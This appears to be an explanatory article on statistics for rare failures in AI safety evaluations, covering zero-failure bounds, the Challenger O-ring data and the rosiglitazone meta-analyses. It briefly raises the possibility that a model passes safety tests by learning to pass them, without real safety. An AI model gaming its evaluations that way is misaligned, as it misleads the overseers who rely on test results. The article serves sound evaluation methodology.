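# Extrapolation beyond tested ranges and zero-event runs in AI safety evaluations

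## Failure rates, runs without failures, and extrapolation

Before an AI model is released, developers and outside testers run safety evaluations on it. They give the model a set of prompts or tasks and count how often an unwanted outcome occurs, such as a harmful answer, a forbidden action, or the completion of a dangerous task like breaking into a computer network. The outcome they count is the *event*, and the probability that one trial under stated conditions produces it is the *event rate*. Many evaluations end with a count of zero. Others end with a trend line, which the testers extend to conditions they did not test. In both cases, people draw conclusions about something no one has yet observed. Engineers and medical statisticians were debating how far such conclusions can go long before chatbots existed.

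### Zero failures and a failure rate of zero

A failure count is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The strict one covers only harmful answers, the medium one adds any answer that is not a refusal, and the broad one also adds gibberish. Relative failure rates change with the definition. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the method of provoking the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, so changing any of those can change the rate even if the model stays the same. The *trial unit* also matters. A trial may be a prompt, a sampled answer or a whole testing campaign, and 300 answers to one prompt are different evidence from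 one answer to each of 300 prompts.

A *zero-event run* is a test run, or a group of trials, in which the event never occurred. It does not prove that the event cannot occur, though people readily take it as proof. Ten rolls of a fair die produce no six about 16% of the time, even though the die has a six on it. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) starts with a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a supporter of a gas pipeline called the safety of its joints "absolute" because no incident had ever been reported at the site. An opponent replied that the risk could only be "very small", which was right but left open how small.

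The distinction matters more because people use AI systems far more often than testers test them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that newer specialised benchmarks often have tens to hundreds of items per task. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 1.2 billion by late September 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

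The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the event rate. An event with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 99.5% chance of never appearing in a test of 500 prompts. If every message carried that risk, the event would occur about 26,000 times a day at the message volume of June 2025. Most messages surely don't carry it, since most people ask for advice, information or help with writing, but at this volume even a small share of risky messages would produce many failures.

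### The binomial model and the rule of three

The usual model for such counts has two ingredients, the number of trials *n* and the event rate *p*. If *p* is the same in every trial and no trial affects another, the probability of exactly *k* events is

P(*k* events) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials produce the event. Statisticians call this the binomial distribution. For zero events it shrinks to something much simpler. Each trial passes without the event with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

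That expression falls as *p* rises: the higher the true rate, the luckier the testers would have to be to see nothing. The *upper confidence bound* is the largest event rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. For 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation to the bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is close to 3 and the bound is close to 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

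Their example, as retold in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), is about a dye that radiologists inject before taking images. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new dye describes 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The upper bound on the new dye's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, so the report is compatible with a rate twelve times that of the old dye. A group of 167 patients given the old dye would have a 78% chance of having no serious reactions, so the report would be unsurprising even if the new dye were no safer.

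*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series.

Now take an AI evaluation with 300 trials and no events. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is 0.994%, against 1% from the shortcut. In a million uses under the same conditions, that leaves room for 9,936 failures. The same arithmetic for other sizes of test gives:

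| Trials, all without the event | Exact 95% bound | 3/*n* | Failures per million uses at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 9,936 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 998 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 |

As the last row illustrates, testers generally need about three times as many trials without failures as there will be uses in deployment. They can then be 95% confident that the expected number of failures in deployment is no more than one.

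The 9,936 is an upper limit, though it is often misread as a forecast. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. For this reason, Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object to using 3/*n* as a best guess. They propose 1/(2.5*n*), which for 300 trials without a failure is 0.13%, or about 1,300 failures in a million. The 95% describes the method. If testers used the rule repeatedly, the true rate would lie above their bound at most one time in 20. This is commonly misread as a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below 1%, and Bowyer and colleagues note that people often interpret confidence intervals that way.

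The calculation also makes two assumptions that the count cannot confirm. The first is that the trials are independent. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of 30, the run provides less information than 300 separate prompts would. The second is that the model, safeguards and mix of inputs are the same in deployment as in the test, so that *p* is the same too. Kaur lists this second requirement as "distributional validity" and adds another, that passing the test should reflect a real safety property and not merely that the model has learned to pass.

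More elaborate methods still rely on these assumptions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next input will expose a failure not seen before, and lets testers stop as soon as the bound drops below their threshold. Its basic version still assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Testers can, however, state how far their claim extends. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an AI evaluation procedure made no false admissions across 20 components. It puts the upper limit on the false-admission rate at 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance, and explicitly offers no guarantee for kinds of component outside the test.

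### Counts just above zero

The error bar that most people learn first fails when a test records no events. It is the observed proportion, *p̂*, plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of trials. With no events, *p̂* and the standard error are both zero, so the interval is 0% ± 0%, whether the test had 3 trials or 3 million. Bowyer and colleagues show the interval shrinking to zero width on a real benchmark of 20 questions.

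Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an alternative in 1934 that works directly from the binomial formula. Lu (2020) gives its two equations in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have that probability.

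Suppose an evaluation finds 2 events in 1,000 trials. The observed proportion is 0.2%, and the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.024% to 0.72%. The interval is asymmetric because the rate cannot fall below zero but could well be several times the observed figure. The rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper bound, so the comparable figure here is 0.63%. With one event the bound would be 0.47%, and with none 0.30%. The first failure therefore raises the bound by only 0.17 percentage points, but it shows that the rate is not zero, provided the scoring is right.

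When a run has no failures, standard software still allocates 2.5% of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval's error to the lower end, even though the lower end is already zero. For 0 failures in 300 trials, this gives an upper end of 1.22% instead of 0.99%. Breitung and Maes consider this excess width a defect and prefer a Bayesian interval. Bowyer and colleagues also find the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice, and recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's approximation. Winkler and colleagues show that the Bayesian result for a zero count depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

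*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule does not establish that the testers saw no events. Two events in 1,000, for example, become "0%" in a table without decimals.

### Inside and outside the tested range

The event rate often varies with a factor such as the dose of a drug, the length of a task, or the number of attempts an attacker makes. Analysts then run groups of trials at several settings of that factor and fit a curve to the results. The *tested range* runs from the lowest to the highest setting tested. Using the curve to estimate the rate between tested settings is interpolation, and using it to estimate the rate outside the tested range is *extrapolation*.

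An invented drug trial shows why the difference matters. Researchers give three groups of 100 patients doses of 2, 3 and 4 units, and 4, 6 and 9 patients react badly, respectively. A straight line that rises by 2.5 percentage points per unit fits every count to within a third of a patient. A curve that multiplies the risk by 1.5 with each unit matches all three exactly. If the researchers repeated the trial, chance alone would typically shift each count by two or three patients, so they have no statistical reason to prefer the line or the curve.

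| Dose | Patients reacting, of 100 | Straight line | Compounding curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 3.5 | not tested | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 9 | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| 8 | not tested | 18.8% | 45.6% |

At a dose of 3.5 the choice of curve hardly matters, because there are observations close by on both sides. At 8, twice the highest dose tested, one curve gives a risk of 19% and the other 46%. Adding patients at doses 2, 3 and 4 would be a slow way to tell which curve is more accurate. A trial at a dose nearer to 8 would be much faster, and knowledge of how the drug acts in the body might be too.

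Suppose a fourth group of 100 patients took a dose of 1 and none of them reacted. The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* applies to this group as it does to any other clean run, though researchers looking for a pattern in the reactions might leave it off the plot because it has none. The straight line implies a risk of 1.3% at dose 1, and so a 26% chance of no reactions among 100 patients. The compounding curve implies a risk of 2.7% and a 7% chance. The clean result is therefore about four times as probable under the line, and this is the only one of the four groups that separates the line from the curve. If the researchers refit the compounding curve to all four groups, the risk has to roughly double with each unit of dose, which takes it past 100% before dose 8, so the curve cannot hold over the whole range.

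How strongly a run without failures favors a lower failure rate depends on which rates are being compared. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. A run with no harmful answers is almost 14 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish the two lower rates.

Applying the bound from 300 clean prompts to a million uses is also an extrapolation, in the number of uses rather than the dose. Three questions are worth asking about any extrapolation: what did the analysts leave out, how far does the claim go beyond the data, and which assumption does it rely on? In the drug trial, the analysts might have left out the clean group at dose 1, and the claim extends to twice the highest tested dose, relying on the assumed shape of the curve. With the 300 prompts, they may have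 left nothing out, but the claim covers more than 3,000 times as many uses as were tested and relies on conditions staying the same.

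## The Challenger launch: undamaged flights left out and a temperature never tested

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and that morning the joints were far colder than at any earlier launch.

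The Challenger launch became a favourite example among statistics teachers because of a plot that made temperature look harmless by leaving out the flights without damage. Adding those flights back is easy, and temperature then no longer looks harmless. But the full plot still doesn't settle how dangerous the launch was, because no shuttle had ever flown with joints that cold.

### The flight record

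By 27 January the shuttle had flown 24 times. The boosters from one flight sank at sea, and engineers had recovered and inspected the other 23 pairs. Each pair had six field joints, which crews assemble at the launch site, and each joint had a primary O-ring and a secondary ring as a backup. Here the event is heat damage to a primary ring, and each primary ring is one trial, so every flight supplies six trials. The counts and temperatures come from *Case study: The Challenger disaster*, part of an online statistics text, with the temperatures converted to Fahrenheit.

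| Joint temperature at launch (°F) | Flights | Damaged rings, of 6 on each flight |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 | 2 |
| 57 | 1 | 1 |
| 58 | 1 | 1 |
| 63 | 1 | 1 |
| 66, 67, 67, 67, 68, 69 | 6 | none |
| 70 | 4 | 1 on two flights, none on the other two |
| 72, 73 | 2 | none |
| 75 | 2 | 2 on one flight, none on the other |
| 76, 76, 78, 79, 81 | 5 | none |

Nine of the 138 rings were damaged, on seven flights. The tested range was 53°F to 81°F, and the forecast for the morning of the launch was about 31°F.

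None of the 24 flights had ended in disaster, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of disaster was 11.7% per flight for launches in similar conditions.

### Temperature with and without the undamaged flights

On the evening of 27 January, NASA held a three-hour teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley report in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989; introduction reprinted in Cherry, *Challenger*) that a plot of O-ring damage against temperature played an important part in the discussion. Its seven points, one for each flight with damage, formed a U. The coldest flight had the most damage, the flight at 75°F had the second most, and the five flights at temperatures in between had one damaged ring each. Participants concluded that the record held no evidence of a temperature effect. The plot left out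 the other 16 flights because, according to the presidential commission that later investigated the accident, the analysts felt that flights without damage contributed no information about temperature.

Including the undamaged flights makes the link between cold and damage clear. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference and damage fell on seven of the 23 flights at random, the four coldest flights would all be damaged only 0.4% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F dividing line was chosen after looking at the data.

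Logistic regression uses the temperatures themselves and needs no dividing line. It assumes that the probability *p* of damage to a ring depends on the joint temperature *t* through

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of damage, and the equation keeps *p* between 0 and 1 at every temperature. The slope *b* is negative if colder rings are more likely to be damaged, and zero if temperature makes no difference. Software finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed counts most probable.

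*Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits the equation to all 23 flights and finds *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156, so each extra degree lowers the odds of damage by about 11%. If the true slope were zero, an estimate this far from zero would occur only about 1.4% of the time. Fitting the same equation to the seven damaged flights alone gives *a* = −1.39 and *b* = +0.0014.

| | All 23 flights | 7 damaged flights only |
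|---|---|---|
| Slope per °F | −0.116 | +0.001 |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Damage probability per ring at 75°F | 2.7% | 22% |
| Damage probability per ring at 53°F | 26% | 21% |
| Damage probability per ring at 31°F (extrapolated) | 82% | 21% |

The slope disappears and the standard error barely grows, so an analyst looking at the second column would see no sign of a problem. The second fit overestimates the risk of damage on warm launches and shows no added risk on a cold one.

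Statisticians call this mistake selecting on the outcome, because whether a flight enters the analysis depends on the result that the analysis should explain. Every flight in the second column has at least one damaged ring because the analyst left out the flights with none. The remaining data can show only how many rings are damaged when a flight has some damage.

Temperature has a much smaller effect on the number of damaged rings when only flights with damage are counted. Under the curve for all flights, the expected number of damaged rings falls from 1.56 at 53°F to 0.16 at 75°F, roughly a tenfold drop. Among flights with at least one damaged ring, the same curve implies an average of 1.87 at 53°F and 1.07 at 75°F, less than a twofold drop. With only seven flights left, a single odd result can hide a drop of that size, and the flight at 75°F with two damaged rings did so. Cherry wonders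 whether people would have read the plot correctly if that flight had had one damaged ring instead of two. They probably would not have done so from the statistics alone, because the slope would then have been about −0.03, still smaller in magnitude than its standard error.

Most of the information about warm launches was in the 96 undamaged O-rings on the 16 flights left out. Medical researchers who pool drug trials must likewise choose whether to include trials with no events.

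### From damaged rings to a lost shuttle

The commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link between cold and O-ring damage. Dalal and colleagues did that analysis with two logistic regressions, one for the number of damaged rings out of six and one for whether a flight had any damage. Both gave strong evidence of a temperature effect.

The second, yes-or-no version discards some detail, but it does not assume that the six rings on a flight fail independently, which is an advantage because they share a launch, a temperature and an assembly crew. Dixon, in *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster*, repeats this version and finds a slope of −0.236, again statistically distinguishable from zero. The predicted probability of some damage is 94% at 53°F and 99.98% at 29°F. Dixon counts the flight whose boosters sank as undamaged, which slightly favours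 a link between cold and damage, since that launch was warm.

But seven crews had survived such damage. A catastrophe would occur only if hot gas got past the primary ring and then the secondary one. Dalal and colleagues therefore added a probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the probabilities of the successive failures that lead to a disaster. They estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, and that postponing the launch until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

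The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to its 1988 audit of NASA's risk methods, works through a chain of this kind. Its regression, which counts only ring erosion, gives each primary ring a 95% probability of eroding at 31°F. Gas had blown past 7 of 24 eroded primary rings, or 29%. In two of those seven cases the secondary ring also eroded, which is again 29%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 7.9% chance of secondary-ring erosion per joint.

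The last link is the probability that a secondary ring fails once the gas attacks it, and the flight record could hardly inform that number. It had happened to two secondary rings, and both had held. Two trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 78%. The National Research Council left the number open and used 25% as an illustration. Over six joints, that makes the chance of disaster

1 − (1 − 0.079 × 0.25)^6 ≈ 11%

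If a secondary ring under attack were certain to fail, the estimated probability of catastrophe would be 39%. So the estimate depends on a zero-event run of two trials as well as on the temperature curve.

### Twenty-two degrees below the coldest flight

A launch at 31°F was 22 degrees below the tested range, which was only 28 degrees wide. In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) call this "enormous extrapolation" the crux of the problem.

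The logistic curve is much less certain at 31°F than at 65°F, where data are plentiful. Its 95% confidence interval for the probability of damage to a ring runs from 4% to 15% at 65°F and from 16% to 99% at 31°F. The National Research Council gives a 90% interval of 50% to 100% for erosion and warns that the extrapolation introduces considerable uncertainty. Small differences in the damage counts also change the estimate. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits a second published version of the counts and gets 99% at 31°F instead of 82%.

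All of those intervals also assume that the logistic shape holds down to 31°F. Michael Lavine criticized the extrapolation in 1991, and Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal (1991) continued the debate in the same journal in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*. The difficulty is easy to reproduce by fitting other curves to the 23 flights. One alternative is the complementary log-log curve, *p* = 1 − exp(−exp(*a* + *bt*)), which is also S-shaped but approaches 100% faster. A cruder one assigns one risk to joints below 65°F and another to warmer joints.

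| Curve fitted to all 23 flights | 70°F | 60°F | 53°F | 31°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5% | 14% | 26% | 82% |
| Complementary log-log | 5% | 13% | 27% | 97% |
| Two levels, changing at 65°F | 4% | 21% | 21% | 21% |

The flight record is not enough to tell which curve is right. The observed counts are almost equally probable under the first two curves and about 1.8 times as probable under the third, but the third has an advantage because its break was placed after looking at the data. Yet at 31°F, the curves give probabilities of damage to a ring ranging from 21% to 97%. Replacing the 95% in the National Research Council's chain with 21% would cut its illustrative 11% chance of disaster to 2.6%.

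One reply is that the engineers had more than a fitted curve, because they had also tested how the O-ring rubber behaved at different temperatures. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002) describe a bench test that the Thiokol engineer Arnie Thompson ran in early 1985. Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, then drew the plates slightly apart at about the speed a joint opens during launch. A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

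This is good evidence for the direction of the trend. After seeing it, it is very hard to believe that rings would seal better at 31°F than at 53°F. The two-level curve is also less plausible, since rubber keeps stiffening as it cools. But the evidence doesn't show how likely a shuttle is to be lost when its rings have a given stiffness, and no one had tested the rings in the high twenties or low thirties.

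Some physical evidence also pointed the other way. Thiokol had fired four boosters on the ground with the rings at 47°F to 50°F, and all the seals held. If each of those boosters had three field joints, as a flight booster did, the logistic curve gives less than a 1% chance that all the joints would escape damage. Either the curve is too steep or the ground firings differed from flights in some important way. Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, takes the second view in *Visual and Statistical Thinking* and calls the ground tests only better than nothing. Robison and colleagues reply that a booster strapped down on its side endures more stress than one in flight. The engineers gave flights more weight than tests, and the coldest flight had come closer to failure than any other.

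### What the engineers argued that night

According to Tufte, two members of the commission's staff drew the famous plot of damaged flights after the accident, to illustrate the poor reasoning of the night before. Much of the popular story, in which the engineers drew the plot, failed to see the trend and so lost the argument, is therefore wrong. Thiokol's engineers had sent NASA 13 charts, which gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights, the ones at 53°F and 75°F. Their analysis thus contained even less temperature data than the plot. Tufte blames the engineers for this and argues that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a proper plot of all the flights.

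Robison and colleagues, who include Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, reject that charge. Their paper is partly a defence by someone involved, but it gives specific reasons. The engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only those two flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data that might explain the damage, but he received none of it. Dixon writes that all the data were available to the decision makers at the time. That may be true of NASA as a whole but not of the people who made the charts.

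Sources also disagree about whether these are air or joint temperatures. Robison and colleagues say most of the temperatures in Tufte's table are air temperatures, which can differ greatly from the temperature of a ring. At the 53°F launch, for example, the air was at 64°F. The National Research Council and the commission's plot both label the same figures as joint temperatures. If Robison and colleagues are right, the horizontal axis of every regression above mixes air and ring temperatures.

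The engineers' main worry was gas blowing past a ring that had not sealed. After the flight at 53°F they had found thick black soot behind two primary rings. After the flight at 75°F the soot was light grey and covered a much smaller arc. The engineers thought this comparison fitted Thompson's bench test, while the managers saw a problem that occurred on both cold and warm days. NASA staff called the data inconclusive. According to Dixon, someone on the call also argued that the engineers could not prove a colder launch was unsafe without data below 53°F.

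In that argument, the lack of tests counts in favour of launching. The engineers instead recommended no launch below 53°F because they had no flight experience at colder temperatures. They were applying a rule against flying in untested conditions when a known fault might get worse, so they didn't need to fit a curve or make an estimate for 31°F. Their case was arguably stronger than the regression would have been, but it failed because the burden of proof had shifted to those who wanted to wait. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

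Still, 53°F was unsafe, even though a shuttle had flown at that temperature and returned. That flight had come nearer to disaster than any other, and Dixon's regression gives a 94% chance of damage at 53°F. Robison and colleagues explain that the engineers would have preferred to stop all flights until they had found and fixed the fault. NASA had decided against that in August 1985, so the engineers used the coldest temperature flown so far as their limit.

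### The same errors in tests of AI models

An AI developer who studies only successful attacks repeats the mistake in the seven-point plot. Suppose testers collect every conversation in which a model gave a harmful answer and find as many short ones as long ones. They cannot tell whether long conversations are riskier without knowing how many conversations of each length had no harmful answer.

Near misses can be misread in a similar way. The shuttle repeatedly returned with eroded O-rings, and managers came to accept the erosion. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026) argues that the same thing is happening in AI companies, where each release without a catastrophe makes the next one feel safer. The argument is by analogy and gives no failure rates, but the statistical reasoning behind it is sound, because surviving a few near misses puts only a loose bound on the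 chance that the next one will be fatal.

AI evaluators can't draw on physical knowledge as the Challenger engineers could. Thompson could squeeze a ring between two plates and learn whether the risk rose or fell with temperature. No comparably settled theory predicts how a model's refusals change as conversations get longer or tasks get harder, so even the direction of a trend may be in doubt beyond the tested range. Analysts who extend a curve past the longest tasks in a test suite therefore have to rely more on the fit. Attackers, who had no counterpart in the Challenger launch, make matters worse because they can search for the conditions in which a model fails.

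AI trials are usually cheap. NASA could not fly a spare shuttle at 31°F to see what would happen, but a developer worried about 200-turn conversations can often test them directly.

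## The rosiglitazone analyses: drug trials with no events

Leaving the undamaged flights out of the Challenger analysis hid the effect of cold, but whether it is an error to leave out results without events depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Medical statisticians have debated this at length over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

Most drug trials are too small to reveal a rare harm, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the results of separate trials. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, screened 116 trials and found 48 that had a randomized control group and lasted more than 24 weeks. They counted heart attacks and deaths from cardiovascular causes, and left out the six trials that had neither. The remaining 42 had 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone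 and 12,283 in control groups.

They compared the groups with an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event with the drug divided by the odds without it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. When events are rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks, so 1 means no difference and 2 means about twice the risk.

| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Control | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
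|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 0.03 |
| Cardiovascular death | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) | 0.06 |

The raw totals, by contrast, show a slightly lower rate of heart attacks in the rosiglitazone patients (0.55%) than in the controls (0.59%). *The Blow Up*, a later review of the dispute, uses these figures to argue that the publicity magnified the risk. But adding up patients across trials undoes the randomization. A large trial called ADOPT had twice as many controls as rosiglitazone patients, and it ran longer than most of the others, so more of its patients had heart attacks. The 40 smaller trials had 11,469 patients on rosiglitazone and only 6,754 controls. The two groups in the totals therefore come from different mixes of trials. A meta-analysis avoids this by comparing patients within each trial before averaging the results.

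### Why the six trials made no difference

Nissen and Wolski used Peto's method, which compares the number of events observed in each trial's drug group, *O*, with the number expected if the drug had no effect, *E*. The logarithm of the pooled odds ratio is the sum of *O* − *E* over all trials, divided by the sum of the variances of *O*. In a trial with no events, *O*, *E* and the variance are all zero, so including the trial doesn't change the result. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies*, ran Peto's method on all 48 trials and got the same intervals as Nissen and Wolski.

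The reason is more general than Peto's formula. Many methods for odds ratios take the total number of events in a trial as given and look only at how those events split between the two groups. If *y*₁ of the *y* events occurred among *n*₁ drug patients and *y*₀ among *n*₀ controls, the likelihood of an odds ratio *ψ*, in the form that *Copas‐Heckman‐Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare‐Event Meta‐Analysis* gives, is

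*L*(*ψ*) = C(*n*₁, *y*₁) C(*n*₀, *y*₀) *ψ*^*y*₁ / Σ C(*n*₁, *k*) C(*n*₀, *y* − *k*) *ψ*^*k*

where the sum runs over every possible number *k* of events in the drug group. With no events, *k* can only be zero, and the expression is 1 divided by 1 for every value of *ψ*. The likelihood is flat. A drug that halves the risk and a drug that multiplies it by ten fit the trial equally well, because there are no events to split.

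The same trial is informative about the absolute rate because the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk in each group, and so also bounds the risk difference (the drug group's risk minus the control group's).

Omitting trials with no events can badly distort an absolute rate. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, found 12 eligible trials with neither outcome, bringing the original 42 trials to 54, with 30,242 patients. In 31 of the 54, with 9,801 patients, nobody died of cardiovascular causes. With Nissen and Wolski's count of 61 deaths, the death rate is 0.20% over all 54 trials but 0.30% if those 31 are left out. Dennett, Overstall and Böhning (2023), in *Zero-Truncated Modelling in a Meta-Analysis on Suicide Data after Bariatric Surgery*, addressed this error in an earlier meta-analysis, which had estimated the suicide rate after weight-loss surgery only from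 studies that reported a suicide. They fitted a model for counts that cannot be zero, and used it to estimate both the rate and the number of missing studies.

### The re-analyses

In August 2007, George Diamond, Leon Bax and Sanjay Kaul published a re-analysis in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They objected to combining such different trials and to a method that excluded trials without events. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the increase in cardiovascular deaths ranged from 17% to 51% across their alternative analyses, compared with 64% in the original. According to *The Blow Up*, they tried six other methods, and none gave a statistically significant increase in heart attacks or deaths.

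HealthDay's *Researchers fault recent meta analysis on rosiglitazone* incorrectly stated in its opening that patients on the drug had neither an increased nor a decreased risk. The re-analysis had found increases in risk, but they were too uncertain to rule out chance, and it called for a purpose-built trial to settle the matter.

Friedrich and colleagues analysed all 54 trials using a risk difference, which can include trials without events, and got p-values of 0.06 for heart attacks and 0.16 for deaths. Unless their software applied a correction, the weaker result came from switching measures and not from the extra trials. The usual formula for their measure, the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference, assigns a trial with no events a difference of zero with an estimated variance of zero, the same flaw as in the 0% ± 0% interval. Adding such trials shrinks the pooled difference and its standard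 error in the same proportion, so the p-value doesn't change.

Other reasonable choices strengthened the case against the drug. When Friedrich and colleagues limited their analysis to comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the only difference between the groups, the p-values were 0.01 for heart attacks and 0.03 for deaths. Nissen and Wolski later updated their own analysis to 56 trials and found an odds ratio of 1.28 for heart attacks, which hardly changed when they added or removed trials with no events. In RECORD, a trial designed to measure cardiovascular outcomes, the estimated increase in heart attacks was 14%, with an interval from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase.

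### Adding half an event

Another common method calculates an odds ratio for each trial and weights it by its precision. This fails if one group has no events, because the calculation divides by zero. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts in the trial's table (patients with and without the event in each group). Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviewers, warn that this usually biases a trial's estimate towards no difference. If the groups differ in size, it also biases the estimate in one direction.

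The second bias appears, for example, in a trial with no events among 200 drug patients and 100 controls. The correction adds 0.5 to each count, giving 0.5 events and 200.5 non-events in the drug group, and 0.5 events and 100.5 non-events in the control group. The odds ratio is then 100.5/200.5, or 0.50, so the trial counts as evidence that the drug halves the risk even though neither group had an event.

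Michael Sweeting and colleagues proposed a better correction in 2004. In the version that StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options* describes, the amounts added are proportional to the group sizes and sum to 1. In this trial, it adds two-thirds to each drug cell and one-third to each control cell, which makes the odds ratio exactly 1.

Each such trial has little weight, but several together can change a conclusion. The following table starts from Nissen and Wolski's result for heart attacks and adds ten invented trials like the one above.

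| Treatment of the ten trials with no events | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.43 | 1.03–1.98 |
| 0.5 added to every cell | 1.34 | 0.97–1.83 |
| Sweeting's correction | 1.40 | 1.02–1.92 |

Adding ten trials without heart attacks has made a significant result insignificant, mostly because of the half-events. Something similar probably happened with the real data, since most of the smaller trials had more patients on rosiglitazone than on the alternative. Friedrich and colleagues found no significant effects with standard 0.5 corrections, while Sweeting's corrections and methods that need no correction gave results close to Peto's.

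### Whether no-event trials carry information about the ratio

*Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses*, a survey of reviews of adverse events, found that 76% of the reviews excluded studies with no events in either group, and only 13% of those reviews discussed how the exclusion might affect their results. Deeks and colleagues defend excluding such studies when calculating odds ratios and risk ratios, arguing that they don't show which treatment is riskier or by how much.

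Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that taking the total number of events as given discards information, since a total of zero is itself a result. This is right if something is known about the underlying risk. But a run with no events barely distinguishes a very low rate from one twice as high, as in Kaur's calculation for AdvBench. A trial with no events is compatible with an untreated risk of practically zero, and if the risk is that low, the trial cannot distinguish between different ratios of treated to untreated risk. How much information the trial provides therefore depends on an assumption about how low the untreated risk could be.

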